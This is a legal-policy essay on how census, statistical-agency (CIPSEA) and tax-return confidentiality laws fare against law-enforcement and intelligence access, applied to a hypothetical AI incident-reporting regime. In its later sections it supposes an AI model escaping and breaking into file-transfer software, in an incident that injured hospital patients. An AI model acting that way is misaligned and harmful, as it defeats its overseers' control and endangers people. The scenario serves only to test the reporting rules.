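A new statute may override an older, conflicting one without naming it, which lawyers call implied repeal. Courts dislike this and try to read the two statutes so that both keep some effect, but it remains a risk for any confidentiality law. Congress could accidentally permit disclosure of the protected files, or an agency could later claim that it had.

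A 1996 law provides that, regardless of any other federal, state or local law, no government entity or official may stop another from sending the immigration service information about a person's citizenship or immigration status. Read literally, this would let a census employee report a household to the immigration authorities. In 1999 the Commerce Department asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for other agencies, whether the 1996 law had that effect.

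The Office of Legal Counsel's *Relationship Between Illegal Immigration Reform and Immigrant Responsibility Act of 1996* (1999) concluded that the 1996 immigration law did not override census secrecy. Randolph Moss, who signed the opinion, argued that Congress was not one of the "entities" the law restrained, because one Congress cannot forbid a later one to legislate. The law therefore overrode only restrictions that officials had adopted on their own, not those that Congress had enacted. Moss added that Congress had always been explicit when it made exceptions to census secrecy, including twice in 1997, the year after the immigration law.

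This reasoning protects only federal statutes. Moss thought the same provision could "comfortably" displace state and local laws against disclosure, and the legislative history supported that reading. A state that promised to keep an AI company's reports secret probably could not use that promise to stop an official from passing on the immigration status of an engineer named in them.

### The Patriot Act opinion of 2010

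The Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, posed a harder case. Section 215 let the FBI ask a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, to order the production of "any tangible things" for certain terrorism and intelligence investigations. The government relied on Section 215 to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. As the 2010 census approached, the Commerce Department's general counsel asked whether the act could force the Secretary of Commerce to give census information to law-enforcement or national-security officers.

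The Office of Legal Counsel's *Census Confidentiality and the PATRIOT Act* (2010) reports that the Justice Department's divisions disagreed about whether the PATRIOT Act overrode census secrecy. The FBI and the Civil Rights Division shared Commerce's view that it did not for records that Commerce held. The Criminal Division offered no view. The National Security Division, which represents the government before the surveillance court, argued that section 215 might allow a judge to order the Secretary of Commerce to hand the records over. The FBI's position is surprising because J. Edgar Hoover had pushed hard for access to the same kind of records seventy years earlier.

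Jeannie Rhee, the deputy assistant attorney general who wrote for the Office, conceded to the National Security Division that the plain meaning of "any tangible things" could include census records, and that Congress had clearly wanted to give investigators substantial new powers. She also assumed, without deciding, that a section 215 order could be directed at another federal agency. The dispute was about whether such general language was enough to repeal a specific protection for census records.

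She relied first on precedent. In 1944, the acting attorney general had concluded that the Archivist could not release census records, even though a statute put all government records under the control of the National Archives and repealed all inconsistent laws. He reasoned that it would take "very clear language" to show that Congress meant to abandon its policy. A 1962 opinion had upheld the secrecy of voluntary census surveys on similar grounds, and Moss had applied the same presumption in 1999.

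A later law can override the presumption if it is clear enough. In 1973, the Office advised that an archives law met this standard and permitted the release of census records after fifty years, although the Bureau and the Archivist had agreed on seventy-two. Congress responded in 1978 by writing the agreement into the statute.

Two of Rhee's other precedents concerned companies' reports to regulators. In 1988, the Office had decided that the Food and Drug Administration could not give trade secrets to Congress's auditors under a general law entitling them to information. In 1980, it had decided that the Federal Reports Act, the wartime law on sharing data between agencies, did not override the confidentiality of safety reports that carmakers had to file with a federal agency. The Office reasoned that firms might fear disclosure to regulators and law-enforcement agencies even more than disclosure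 to competitors, and would file less complete reports if they expected it. The 1980 opinion is probably a closer precedent for AI incident reports than anything about the census, since it dealt with mandatory reports about the safety of a company's products.

Rhee then turned to the text of the Patriot Act. Section 215 did not mention the census or contain a phrase such as "notwithstanding any other law". Other parts of the act did contain such phrases, including a clause that opened confidential education data to terrorism investigators, so Congress had known how to override a secrecy law when it wanted to. The National Security Division replied that, under one clause, the act's provisions were to have "maximum effect". Rhee answered that this clause applied only if a court had held a provision invalid, and no court had.

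The legislative history was less one-sided. In 2006, Congress required senior FBI officials to approve section 215 applications for especially sensitive material, such as library, gun-sale, tax, school and medical records. Census records were not on the list, which Rhee took as a sign that Congress had not thought section 215 reached them. In 2001, however, the Senate rejected Senator Russ Feingold's amendment to exempt any records that a federal or state law protected from investigators. This looks like the best evidence that section 215 did reach census records, because senators declined to preserve existing confidentiality laws. Rhee answered that nobody in the debate had mentioned the census. That is true, but senators who voted down a general exemption had no particular reason to discuss each law it would have preserved.

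She concluded that neither section 215 nor any other provision of the Patriot Act required the Secretary to disclose protected census information. I think this conclusion is sound if one accepts the presumption on which it mostly depends.

Census secrecy rests on a century of statutes, court rulings and official opinions, while a confidentiality law passed in 2025 has no such history.

Rhee's opinion covers only census information held by the Commerce Department. It does not address copies held elsewhere or answers that an agency might intercept on their way to the Bureau. She also declined to say that section 215 left other confidentiality laws intact. State confidentiality laws would have been even more vulnerable. Senator Orrin Hatch had opposed Feingold's amendment partly because it would let "a host of state-law provisions" obstruct national-security investigations. Congress allowed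 the expanded section 215 to lapse in March 2020, but the same argument could arise under any later surveillance law with equally general wording.

### Why an executive opinion is weaker than a ruling

Opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel bind the executive branch, so the National Security Division had to follow this one despite having argued against it. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which learned of this through a lawsuit, the division also cited the opinion to the surveillance court in an unrelated application, as a statement of the department's legal position.

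But the Office can withdraw its opinions, as it did in 2004 with one on interrogation. A Supreme Court ruling such as *Baldrige* binds the government until the Court overrules it or Congress changes the law, and a judge can enforce it against an unwilling official. Nobody outside the government took part in the 2010 deliberations, and a census respondent could not enforce the resulting opinion in court as a judgment.

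In 2018, while the Trump administration was trying to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, the Justice Department avoided saying whether it still agreed with the 2010 opinion. Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, asked John Gore, the acting head of the Civil Rights Division, about it. Gore's chief of staff, Ben Aguiñaga, drafted a reply that did not answer the question. "I don't think we want to say too much there," he wrote in an email, in case the issues came up "for renewed debate". Gore told Congress only that the department would obey all laws protecting the confidentiality of responses. The email became public in a lawsuit over the citizenship question, according to Talking Points Memo's *Newly Released DOJ Email Prompts Questions About Census Confidentiality*.

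This does not show that anyone planned to reverse the opinion. Sasha Samberg-Champion, a former lawyer in the Civil Rights Division, warned against reading much into the exchange, though he noted that the department had passed up a chance to reassure people. A promise to obey all confidentiality laws also gives little assurance when the dispute is over what those laws require.

EFF spent four years suing under the Freedom of Information Act before the government released the opinion in 2015. Mark Rumold, an EFF lawyer, said in Government Executive's *Secret Justice Department Memo Reveals Census Data Is Off Limits* that it was the first limit on section 215 he had seen the government admit. The secret interpretation favored confidentiality, but people filling in their census forms could not have known if it had gone the other way.

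### Tables about Arab Americans

While lawyers were debating access to individual records, the Census Bureau gave security officials data on people of Arab ancestry without breaking any secrecy rule. In 2002 it gave the Customs Service a table of larger towns and cities where at least 1,000 people had reported Arab ancestry. In late 2003 it gave customs officials, by then part of the Department of Homeland Security, a table that counted people of Arab ancestry by postal code and separated them into groups such as Egyptians, Iraqis and Syrians. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, obtained the correspondence in 2004 through a public-records request.

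Customs officials said they wanted to know which airports needed signs in Arabic. The Bureau pointed out that the figures came from data it had already published. Both explanations may be true, but counts by postal code are much more detailed than anyone needs to choose airport signs. Arab American groups thought they resembled the tables that had helped the army in 1942. The Bureau afterwards required senior officials to approve such requests from law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. This was an internal policy, which a later director could change.

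Section 9 did not stop the Bureau from sharing the tables, because they named nobody and describing a group is a statistical purpose. Section 8(b) also allows the Bureau to make special tables for other agencies. Only the rule against detriment could have limited how Homeland Security used them. Putting up signs harms nobody, but if officials had used the counts to choose neighborhoods for raids, residents could have argued that this was to their detriment. They would first have had to find out which table the officials had used. They would also have faced the old difficulty of showing that a total for an area "relates to" any one person in it.

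### The changes of 2026

The rule against detriment also appeared, word for word, in a federal regulation that the Census Bureau removed on 23 January 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the Bureau said that the regulation merely repeated section 8(c), which takes effect without a regulation, and that restating statutes risks misinterpretation. It presented the removal as part of a wider effort to cut unnecessary rules. It also skipped the usual public comment period, saying that comments could not affect whether the removal was appropriate.

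The Bureau is right about the law. An agency cannot repeal a statute by deleting a regulation that quotes it, so U.S. Code section 8(c) still applies. The deleted text also belonged to rules covering people's requests for old census records of themselves or their relatives, not requests by Homeland Security. The Census Project's *Rule Change on Furnishing Personal Census Data*, a notice from a coalition that campaigns for an accurate census, reported the change without objecting to it.

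There are still reasons to object to removing the regulation. Officials who handle requests work from regulations more often than from the statute, and keeping a reminder that information must not harm the people it describes takes almost no effort. Public comments could at least have tested the Bureau's claim that the regulation served no independent function. These objections concern the protection's visibility, however, and would matter much more if the government later tried to narrow section 8(c) itself.

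A Commerce Department order of June 2026 matters more in practice because it restricts the use of statistical noise, meaning small random changes to published figures. If three people of Iraqi ancestry live on a block, the published table might show two or five. Without some such protection, a person with enough overlapping tables can work out individual answers. The Bureau adopted a formal version of the method, called differential privacy, for the 2020 census. Its own statisticians had reconstructed records from the published 2010 tables and, by matching them with other data, correctly identified about one person in six.

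The argument for restricting noise is that it makes the data less accurate. States use block-level figures to draw voting districts, and Alabama sued in 2021 because it thought the altered numbers would distort those districts. Small towns and researchers who study small populations have similar complaints. Some demographers also doubt the Bureau's experiment, because a guess based on a neighborhood's makeup will often be correct by chance. The Congressional Research Service described the choice as a balance between adding so much noise that the data become useless and adding so little that they are unprotected.

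The argument against the restriction is that section 9(a)(2) still forbids publishing data that lets a reader identify someone, and noise was the Bureau's main way of complying. Older methods, such as leaving out small counts or swapping records between areas, also remove or distort figures. Members of small groups are the most exposed, because a random change of two hides much more in a count of three than in a count of three thousand. A security agency could look for such a group in the more exact tables on the Bureau's website without a subpoena or any exception to Title 13.

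## Statistical agencies, the Patriot Act and CIPSEA

The Census Bureau has had a strong secrecy law for most of the past century, but in 2001 most other federal agencies that collected statistics had much weaker protection. Tom Sawyer, an Ohio congressman, said at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Government Reform's *H.R. 5215, Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002* (2002) that more than 70 agencies or units collected statistical data on people or businesses. He said regulations protected that data at only 12 of them, and statutes protected it at only a handful.

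Confidentiality protections at the energy and education statistical agencies had different weaknesses. The energy agency's own statutes required it to give companies' answers to law enforcement. The education agency had a strong confidentiality law, but Congress amended it to give prosecutors access to the data within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks.

### Energy data and the 1991 opinion

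The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical arm of the Department of Energy, can compel any company in the energy supply chain to answer its surveys. Congress wanted other officials to use the results. One provision of the U.S. Code (2004) requires EIA's head to promptly give other offices in the department any information they decide relates to their work.

Oil companies objected to this arrangement early on. In the late 1970s EIA ordered 27 energy companies to file detailed financial reports, and it was prepared to give company-level data to the Justice Department and the FTC on written request. Eight of the companies sued (Judge Stapleton, 1979, *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy*). They lost, and in 1981 the Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal. Justice Powell (1981) dissented, warning that EIA's power to collect data should not become "a blanket discovery authority"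 for the two enforcement agencies. Discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains evidence from the other, has legal safeguards that a survey form lacks.

Ten years later, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further than EIA's original plan. According to an EIA summary, the Office concluded on 20 March 1991 that the Federal Energy Administration Act requires EIA to give company-specific data to the Justice Department, or to any other federal agency that requests it for official use. Official use may include enforcing federal law.

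The opinion is hard to find. The Office of Legal Counsel left it out of the preliminary edition of its selected opinions for 1991, whose foreword acknowledges that a substantial number of that year's opinions are missing. EIA's summary, which gives the conclusion without the reasoning, is probably accurate, since a statistical agency has little motive to exaggerate its duty to share data and an EIA official described the same obligation in 2016. The conclusion also fits the Office's other opinions. In 1980 the Office had protected carmakers' safety reports from a general data-sharing law, whereas the energy statutes specifically required sharing.

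Enforcement agencies had a reasonable case for access. In 2001 EIA proposed to keep more data about individual power plants confidential, including some operating figures. Staff at the FTC (2001) objected that this could make it harder for regulators and enforcers to monitor energy markets. An investigator who suspects a plant's owner of overcharging needs to know that plant's costs, and an industry average would help little.

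### Section 508 and the education files

The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) surveys students, teachers and schools. A 1994 law made identifiable answers to its surveys immune from legal process and barred anyone from using them in a legal proceeding without the person's consent. This protection was stronger than what most statistical agencies had, and as written, it would have blocked any subpoena for those answers.

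*NCES and the Patriot Act*, by Seltzer and Anderson, traces how quickly confidentiality protection for the National Center for Education Statistics' records was weakened after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Seltzer and Anderson heard second-hand that within five days of the attacks someone had proposed using the records against terrorism. By 17 September the government's statistical policy office was trying to stop or limit the proposal. Three days later the Justice Department sent Congress a draft bill that included it. The first House bill left the provision out, the Senate's version restored it as section 508, and President Bush signed the Patriot Act on 26 October.

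Accounts differ on who wanted it. Robert Gellman, a privacy consultant, wrote in Route Fifty's *Education statistics agency plays loose with privacy* that the Center itself had asked for the power to give its records to the Justice Department. The Center told Seltzer and Anderson that law-enforcement agencies were responsible for developing the bill. The earliest known text came from the Justice Department, which fits the Center's account better, but the Center could still have asked privately in the first few days.

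Under section 508 as enacted, the Attorney General or a senior deputy applies in writing to a court for an order, without notifying anyone whose records are at stake. The application must certify that "specific and articulable facts" give reason to believe the records are relevant to an authorized investigation or prosecution of terrorism. If it does, the court "shall issue" the order. The official does not have to set out the facts, and the clause gives the judge no power to test them. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, objected that an order would rest on "a mere certification".

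The Attorney General has to show little to get the order, although a judge's signature makes the standard look high. His request resembles the letter that Treasury Secretary Morgenthau wrote in 1943 to get names from the census, but it improves on that letter by leaving a record with a court. Once the Attorney General has the files, he may keep them, share them and use them as evidence at trial. He must follow guidelines to protect their confidentiality, but he writes those guidelines himself after consulting the Secretary of Education.

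Section 508 also covered answers that people had already given under the old promise. Gellman thought the police could get records from schools in other ways and that the section would mainly discourage schools from cooperating. He also pointed out that the Justice Department had recently counted drunk and unruly airline passengers among its terrorism cases.

The Center did not mention section 508 on its website until 12 April 2002, more than five months after the law took effect, and Seltzer and Anderson found surveys with outdated assurances still going through government approval that year. By late June the Center had received no requests under the section, so there is no sign that the section helped investigators much in its first eight months, when demand should have been strongest.

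Congress kept the clause despite objections from the president of the American Statistical Association, moving it into a new confidentiality section in the Education Sciences Reform Act of November 2002. Section 508 had covered records held by the Center. The current version, in Title 20 of the U.S. Code, covers records held by the director of the Institute of Education Sciences, a larger body that also runs research and evaluation programs. The clause has no expiry date, whereas the wartime law that opened the census lapsed in 1947.

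The move left a drafting error. The clause applies "notwithstanding subsections (a) and (b)", which contained the secrecy rules in the old law, but the new section puts those rules in subsections (c) and (d). Read literally, the clause no longer overrides the immunity from legal process. A court would probably treat this as a clerical error, because the clause would otherwise have almost no effect. Only the government appears before the judge, so there may be no one to raise the point.

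### How CIPSEA works

Six weeks after the education law, Congress passed the *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002* (CIPSEA) to give all federal agencies one standard in place of the patchwork that Sawyer had described. Sawyer told the hearing that the "firewalls" around identifiable data seemed at risk after September 11. He also repeated the belief, later disproved by the discovery of the Washington list, that the Census Bureau had not turned over individual records during the Second World War.

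Congress re-enacted CIPSEA in 2019 as part of Title 44 of the U.S. Code. The law protects data only if an agency collects it under a pledge of confidentiality and for exclusively statistical purposes. The agency's staff and agents may then use the data only for those purposes.

CIPSEA defines a "nonstatistical purpose" broadly. The term covers any use of identifiable data for an "administrative, regulatory, law enforcement, adjudicatory, or other purpose" that affects the rights, privileges or benefits of a particular respondent, as well as release under the Freedom of Information Act. A respondent can be a person or a company, and can be the subject of the information rather than its supplier. Data is identifiable if a reader could reasonably infer the respondent's identity, even indirectly.

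An agency may disclose identifiable data for a nonstatistical use only if the respondent gives informed consent, the head of the agency approves and no other law forbids it. Sworn staff or agents who knowingly and willfully disclose protected data to someone not entitled to it face up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

The act has a few exceptions and omissions that matter for a firewall:

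- As enacted in 2002, it lets an agency send data to prosecutors if the respondent lied in its answers, unless another federal law forbids this.
- The penalty applies to the collecting agency's sworn staff and agents. An FBI agent who received the data and misused it would not fall under it.
- The main confidentiality section, in the U.S. Code, does not protect the respondent's own copy. The St. Regis Paper Company would lose its case again.
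- That section also lacks the phrase "immune from legal process", which appears in the education law. A court might well read the ban on disclosure as having the same effect, as the Supreme Court did with census data in *Baldrige*, but the express phrase is safer.

The "efficiency" half of the act lets the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Bureau of Economic Analysis share business data for statistical purposes. The agencies must first agree in writing on what they will share, why, and which staff may see it. The receiving agency's staff are then subject to the same penalties as the staff of the agency that collected the data. Each agency must also record who looks at confidential data and for which project.

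CIPSEA closed part of the gap in protection for energy data. It lists the energy statutes that required sharing and forbids EIA to disclose identifiable data under them for nonstatistical purposes. But the ban covers only data that EIA collects under a pledge of confidentiality and designates as exclusively statistical. In 2018, EIA used CIPSEA for 11 surveys, including those on gasoline prices and natural gas in underground storage. Most of its other data remained open to requests from enforcement agencies.

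### Which law governs education records

For NCES, the two laws seem to conflict. The education law lets the Attorney General obtain a student's answers with a court order, while CIPSEA forbids any nonstatistical disclosure without consent. NCES's *Confidentiality Laws* describes both laws without explaining which prevails. It says the data remains confidential "in all instances" because the Attorney General must protect it too, but that is hard to reconcile with his right to use it as evidence at trial.

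The argument that CIPSEA prevails is that Congress passed it after the Patriot Act, wrote it in absolute terms, and re-enacted it in 2019. CIPSEA has no exception for terrorism. The Patriot Act's education clause expressly overrides only parts of its own section, not a separate statute such as CIPSEA.

The case for the education clause is stronger, though no court appears to have settled the matter. The clause deals specifically with these records, so the presumption against implied repeal favors it over a later general law. That presumption protected confidentiality when the Justice Department (2010) applied it to census records, but here it would defeat confidentiality. The energy provisions also support the education clause, because Congress named the energy laws that CIPSEA was to override and did not name the education clause, which it had kept six weeks earlier.

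The Center can avoid some of the conflict through what it tells respondents. In January 2002, the Center and the government's health statisticians began warning respondents to a joint survey that their answers might be used "to investigate or prosecute acts of terrorism". The warning is honest, but it may weaken the protection, because a government lawyer could argue that answers given after reading it were never collected for exclusively statistical purposes, so CIPSEA does not apply.

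### Cybersecurity screening and the reworded pledges

CIPSEA pledges traditionally promised that only the statistical agency's staff and sworn agents would see identifiable answers. The Federal Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2015 made that promise impossible to keep in full. It requires civilian agencies to screen their internet traffic with a system that the Department of Homeland Security must provide. When traffic matches a pattern associated with known malicious software, the system can set it aside for Homeland Security's analysts to inspect, and that traffic might include part of someone's survey answers.

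The 2015 act explicitly allows this access even if other laws would prevent it, whereas section 215 of the Patriot Act had no such explicit language. The 2015 act also lets Homeland Security use the information only for cybersecurity.

Statistical agencies responded by changing their pledges. In 2016 EIA told respondents to nine surveys that it would use their information "for statistical purposes only" and keep it confidential. In 2017 it filed new instructions for its weekly gas-storage survey. These instructions appear in its *Natural Gas Data Collection Program* under the heading "CIPSEA Confidentiality Pledge Revision". Around this time, agencies revised their pledges to mention that the government screens data sent to its systems.

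This exception matters little for ordinary surveys, since a figure for gas in storage is unlikely to resemble malicious software. But if Norwick reported its AI model's escape to a federal agency, the logs it sent might contain the code the model had used to break into the file-transfer software. A properly working screening system could flag that code, and Homeland Security's analysts would then see the most sensitive part of the report before the regulator did. They could use it only for cybersecurity, but that would still let them use a description of an unrepaired software flaw. A regulator could reduce this risk by having companies encrypt their reports before sending them.

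### One incident report under two laws

CIPSEA's greatest strength is its broad definition of nonstatistical purposes, but that breadth is also why an AI regulator cannot adopt the statute unchanged. The definition treats "regulatory" use the same as use by the police. A regulator that collected incident reports under a CIPSEA pledge could not use a report to order the company to fix its controls or to fine it for ignoring an earlier warning.

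CIPSEA covers only federal agencies and leaves the confidentiality of state-collected data to state law. Suppose, therefore, that Norwick sends its report on the hospital incident to a federal office. That office could be a statistical bureau that collects the report under a CIPSEA pledge, or a safety regulator that collects it under a law whose only confidentiality rule is a public-records exemption.

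| Who wants the report, and why | Filed under a statistical pledge | Filed under a regulatory duty |
|---|---|---|
| A journalist wants to read it | The bureau must refuse | The regulator may refuse under the exemption |
| The NSA wants the software flaw | The bureau may not hand over the report without Norwick's consent | The regulator may hand it over if it chooses |
| A prosecutor wants to pursue the engineer | She cannot use the bureau's copy, but can demand the logs from Norwick | She can ask the regulator, Norwick or both |
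| A safety official wants to order better alarms | The official cannot use the report | The official can use it |
| The maker of the file-transfer software needs a warning | The bureau would probably need Norwick's consent | The regulator can send one |
| A researcher wants to count escapes across the industry | Permitted, if the totals identify nobody | Permitted, if the regulator agrees |

The statistical pledge keeps the NSA and the prosecutor away from the bureau's copy, but it also keeps the safety official away. That would do little for the two injured patients or for the next hospital that uses the same software. Consent would solve only part of this, because Norwick might gladly agree to warn the software's maker but is unlikely to agree to be fined. If the reporting form asked about staff, the engineer might also count as a respondent, and the bureau might then need the engineer's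 consent to disclose the part about the alarm.

There are so few large AI developers that almost any useful table would indirectly identify one, which CIPSEA forbids. An AI bureau might therefore have to withhold its statistics, and even researchers might get very little.

Gellman argued that a record cannot be both statistical and administrative, and that a single administrative use makes it no longer statistical. He was thinking of the police, but his rule applies equally to a well-meaning safety inspector. A legislature could still borrow parts of CIPSEA, such as the criminal penalty, the access records and the consent rule, and replace "exclusively statistical" with a short list of safety uses. It could also split the data between two bodies. Either way, it would have to decide which enforcement actions to allow, a question that rarely arises under CIPSEA because the law allows almost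 none.

EIA's experience suggests that companies may not understand such a compromise. Bournazian's *Survey Respondents' Perceptions on Data Confidentiality and Data Sharing* describes 2015 interviews with staff who filled in EIA's surveys at 57 energy companies. Two-thirds did not know that EIA had a legal duty to share energy data with other federal departments, although about half of the confidentiality text in the survey instructions explained it. More than a third thought "confidential" meant that the data stayed between their company and EIA.

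When the interviewers asked about the sharing, 74% of the companies had no concerns. Most wanted confidentiality to protect them from competitors, and more worried about university researchers seeing their data (39%) than about other federal agencies seeing it (26%). These results are evidence against the claim that companies stop reporting candidly once they expect other agencies to see their answers. But only 57 of the 243 companies contacted agreed to take part, and the survey measured their opinions, not the accuracy of their returns. A monthly report of refinery output also seldom incriminates the person who fills it in. But Norwick's report describes injured patients and a disabled alarm, so the company's lawyers would probably read the instructions before anyone filed it.

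## How tax-return secrecy was built and where it opens to intelligence agencies

CIPSEA protects data largely by stopping the agency that collected it from acting on it. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could not work under that rule, because it collects returns to tax people and prosecute those who cheat. Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code lets the IRS use returns for these purposes while keeping them from most of the government, which makes it a closer model for an AI regulator than any statistical law. Unlike the census law, Section 6103 also sets out procedures for giving files to intelligence agencies.

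### Returns on presidential order

The United States has at times made tax information public. During the Civil War, officials posted it on courthouse doors so that neighbors would watch each other, according to the Treasury Department's *Scope and Use of Taxpayer Confidentiality and Disclosure Provisions* (2000). Congress made tax information public again in 1924, and newspapers filled pages with what people had paid. In 1934 Congress required taxpayers to file a "pink slip" with their income and tax for anyone to inspect, but repealed the rule before it took effect, partly because people feared that kidnappers would use the slips to find victims.

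A less conspicuous rule lasted, in its basic form, until 1976. In 1909 Congress made corporate tax returns "public records", but a year later it allowed people to inspect them only on the president's order, under Treasury regulations that he approved. Congress carried this rule into the income tax of 1913. For most of the time it was in force, the rule kept returns from the public but let the president decide which agencies could see them. The Treasury kept individuals' returns to itself until 1920, then made them generally available to federal agencies. Agencies' use of returns grew almost without restraint from the 1940s to the 1960s, until returns had become "a generalized governmental asset". The Treasury Department thought it had been unrealistic to expect presidents to refuse agencies that wanted more information.

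In 1973 President Nixon signed two executive orders that let the Agriculture Department inspect all farmers' tax returns "for statistical purposes". Justice Department officials told Congress that the orders were prototypes for opening other returns to other agencies. After hostile hearings, Nixon revoked both orders in March 1974.

Congress was also learning about requests that had no such legal form. The Senate's Watergate committee heard that John Dean, the White House counsel, had sought political information from the IRS about "enemies". It also heard that the White House had received information about IRS investigations of the businessman Howard Hughes and Nixon's friend Charles Rebozo. One of the House Judiciary Committee's proposed articles of impeachment accused Nixon of trying to obtain confidential tax information for purposes the law did not authorize.

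Congress needed different remedies for the farm orders and the "enemies" requests. Nixon had the legal power to issue the farm orders, so Congress could prevent more of them only by taking that power away. A ban alone would be less effective against the "enemies" requests, because officials had made and fulfilled them in private. Deterring those requests also required records that outsiders could inspect and penalties that officials feared.

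Senators agreed that the old law was too loose but disagreed about how much access prosecutors should have to tax returns. Russell Long of Louisiana wanted easier access to fight organized and white-collar crime, and his side argued that the Justice Department was part of the same government as the IRS: "It is all one Government." Lowell Weicker of Connecticut led the opposing side, which accepted that prosecutors would find it cheaper and easier to go to the IRS but held that people prepared their returns for the IRS and no one else. The Tax Reform Act of 1976 was a compromise that let prosecutors see returns only after a judge had agreed.

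### A ban and a closed list

Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code makes tax returns and return information confidential and bars federal employees from disclosing them "except as authorized by this title". The ban also binds former employees, state officials and most of the outsiders who receive tax data under an exception.

Subsections (c) to (o) list the exceptions. A typical exception names the recipient, the purpose and what the recipient must do to get the data. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, for example, can ask in writing for taxpayers' mailing addresses, solely to find people who may have been exposed to hazards at work. The law prohibits disclosure to any agency or for any purpose not on the list, however good the reason, whereas the old law left the decision to the president.

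Three definitions decide how much each exception opens:

- **Return information** is almost everything in a tax file. It includes a person's identity, income, debts and deductions, whether the IRS is auditing them, and any other data that the IRS receives, records or prepares about a return or a possible tax liability. It excludes data that cannot identify a taxpayer directly or indirectly.
- **Taxpayer return information** is the part of return information that the taxpayer, or someone acting for them, gave to the IRS.
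- **Taxpayer identity** is a person's name, mailing address or taxpayer number, or a combination of these.

Suppose a baker files a return and shows an auditor her ledger. Her bank reports the interest it paid her, and a former employee writes to the IRS that she hides cash sales. All of this is return information, but only the return and the ledger are taxpayer return information. The distinction depends on who supplied the information, so the employee's accusation gets weaker protection even though it could hurt the baker more than anything in her ledger.

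Her address is harder to classify. It is ordinarily taxpayer return information, because she wrote it on her return. But several of the exceptions provide that, for their purposes, a taxpayer's identity "shall not be treated as taxpayer return information", which puts her address in the less protected category.

### Safeguards, records and penalties

Most agencies that receive tax data must first satisfy the IRS that they can protect it. They have to store it in a secure place, restrict access to staff whose duties require it, log requests and disclosures, and report on their procedures. When they have finished, federal agencies must return the data, make it undisclosable or keep protecting it. The IRS can cut off an agency that fails to comply, and Congress's auditors may inspect the agency's arrangements. These rules keep restrictions attached to shared data much better than the wartime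 census law did. The Treasury Department noted that the rules do not apply to tax information that the president and the White House obtain under their own subsection, an exception that seems strange given the law's origins.

The IRS must also keep a permanent record of requests and disclosures, including their reasons and dates. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which has members from both houses of Congress, can examine these records, and the IRS prepares an annual summary for the public. This gives people outside the executive branch a way to detect misuse. However, the record-keeping rule exempts many kinds of disclosure, including some to the Justice Department in tax cases.

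Before 1977, an unlawful disclosure was a misdemeanor with a maximum of one year in prison. Congress then made willful disclosure a felony with up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $5,000, which a general sentencing law may raise to $250,000. The Congressional Research Service notes that the maximum is much the same for census staff. But the Internal Revenue Code's *Unauthorized disclosure of information* applies to any current or former federal employee, so an FBI agent who leaks a return that the IRS gave him commits the same crime as an IRS clerk who leaks one. CIPSEA's penalty probably would not cover the agent.

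In 1997 Congress made it a separate crime to look at a return without authority, even if the person tells nobody. Neither this crime nor unlawful disclosure is defined by how the information is used. If an investigator lawfully obtained the baker's file for a fraud case and then consulted it for an unrelated one, a prosecutor would have to argue that the second look was an unauthorized inspection.

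Taxpayers can also sue. They can recover their actual losses or $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure, whichever is greater. The law sets a minimum because lost privacy is hard to value in money. Courts can add punitive damages for willful or grossly negligent conduct. Since 1982, lawsuits over a federal employee's disclosure have been brought against the United States instead of the employee, which makes payment more certain but probably deters individual officials less.

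The right to sue has a large gap, because a taxpayer cannot recover damages if the official acted on a good-faith but mistaken reading of the law. This is fair to a clerk who misreads a complicated statute, but it also means that people may recover nothing if the government discloses their files under a new interpretation that it adopted in good faith but that is wrong.

### Access for crime, terrorism and intelligence

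The table lists the main procedures for using tax files in criminal and terrorism cases that are not about tax. The last column gives the number of disclosures in 2020, from the Joint Committee on Taxation's *JCT Publishes IRS Return Disclosure Data for 2020* (2021).

| Procedure | Who asks | What they must show | What they can get | Disclosures in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court order for a crime | A US attorney or senior Justice Department official | Reasonable cause to believe a specific crime occurred and the file may be relevant, and no other reasonable source | Any return or return information | 9,997 |
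| Written request for a crime | An agency head, an inspector general or a listed Justice Department official | The taxpayer's name and address, the tax periods, the legal authority and specific reasons | Information the taxpayer did not supply, plus identity | 13,791 |
| IRS tip about terrorism | Nobody; the IRS acts on its own | The information may relate to terrorism | The same | 0 |
| Police request about terrorism | The head of a federal law-enforcement agency, or a delegate | Specific reasons why the information may be relevant | The same | 0 |
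| Intelligence request about terrorism | A qualifying Justice or Treasury official, or the director of the Secret Service | The same | The same | 0 |
| Court order for terrorism | A US attorney or senior Justice Department official | Reasonable cause to believe the file may be relevant to a terrorism matter | Any return or return information | 0 |

To investigate an ordinary crime, a prosecutor applies to a judge for tax information without telling the taxpayer. The judge weighs the facts and may refuse, unlike a judge asked for education records under the Patriot Act. The prosecutor must also explain why she cannot reasonably get the information elsewhere, which discourages her from going to the IRS merely because it is convenient.

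No judge reviews a written request in an ordinary criminal case. If the request is complete, the law provides that the IRS "shall disclose" the information. The IRS can refuse if disclosure would expose a confidential informant or seriously impair a tax investigation, but not because it considers the request excessive. The taxpayer's main protection is that only staff "personally and directly engaged" in the case may receive the information, and they may use it only for that case.

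Under an AI law built the same way, agencies would need a judge's approval to see the logs and explanations that Norwick filed. They would need only a written request to see what the hospital told the regulator about the incident, or a colleague's letter accusing the engineer of switching off the alarm. This would encourage Norwick to be candid, since its own account would be better protected. It would do less to protect the engineer, and might discourage colleagues from coming forward. A legislature that borrowed the structure would probably do better to protect statements according to how sensitive they are rather than who made them.

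Congress added the terrorism procedures in January 2002, four months after the September 11 attacks. They cover acts of domestic or international terrorism, as the criminal code defines them, and threats and activities involving such acts. Unlike the older rules, they let an investigator seek a court order without identifying a specific crime or showing that other sources are inadequate, and they let staff at intelligence agencies receive tax information for analysis even if nobody expects a prosecution.

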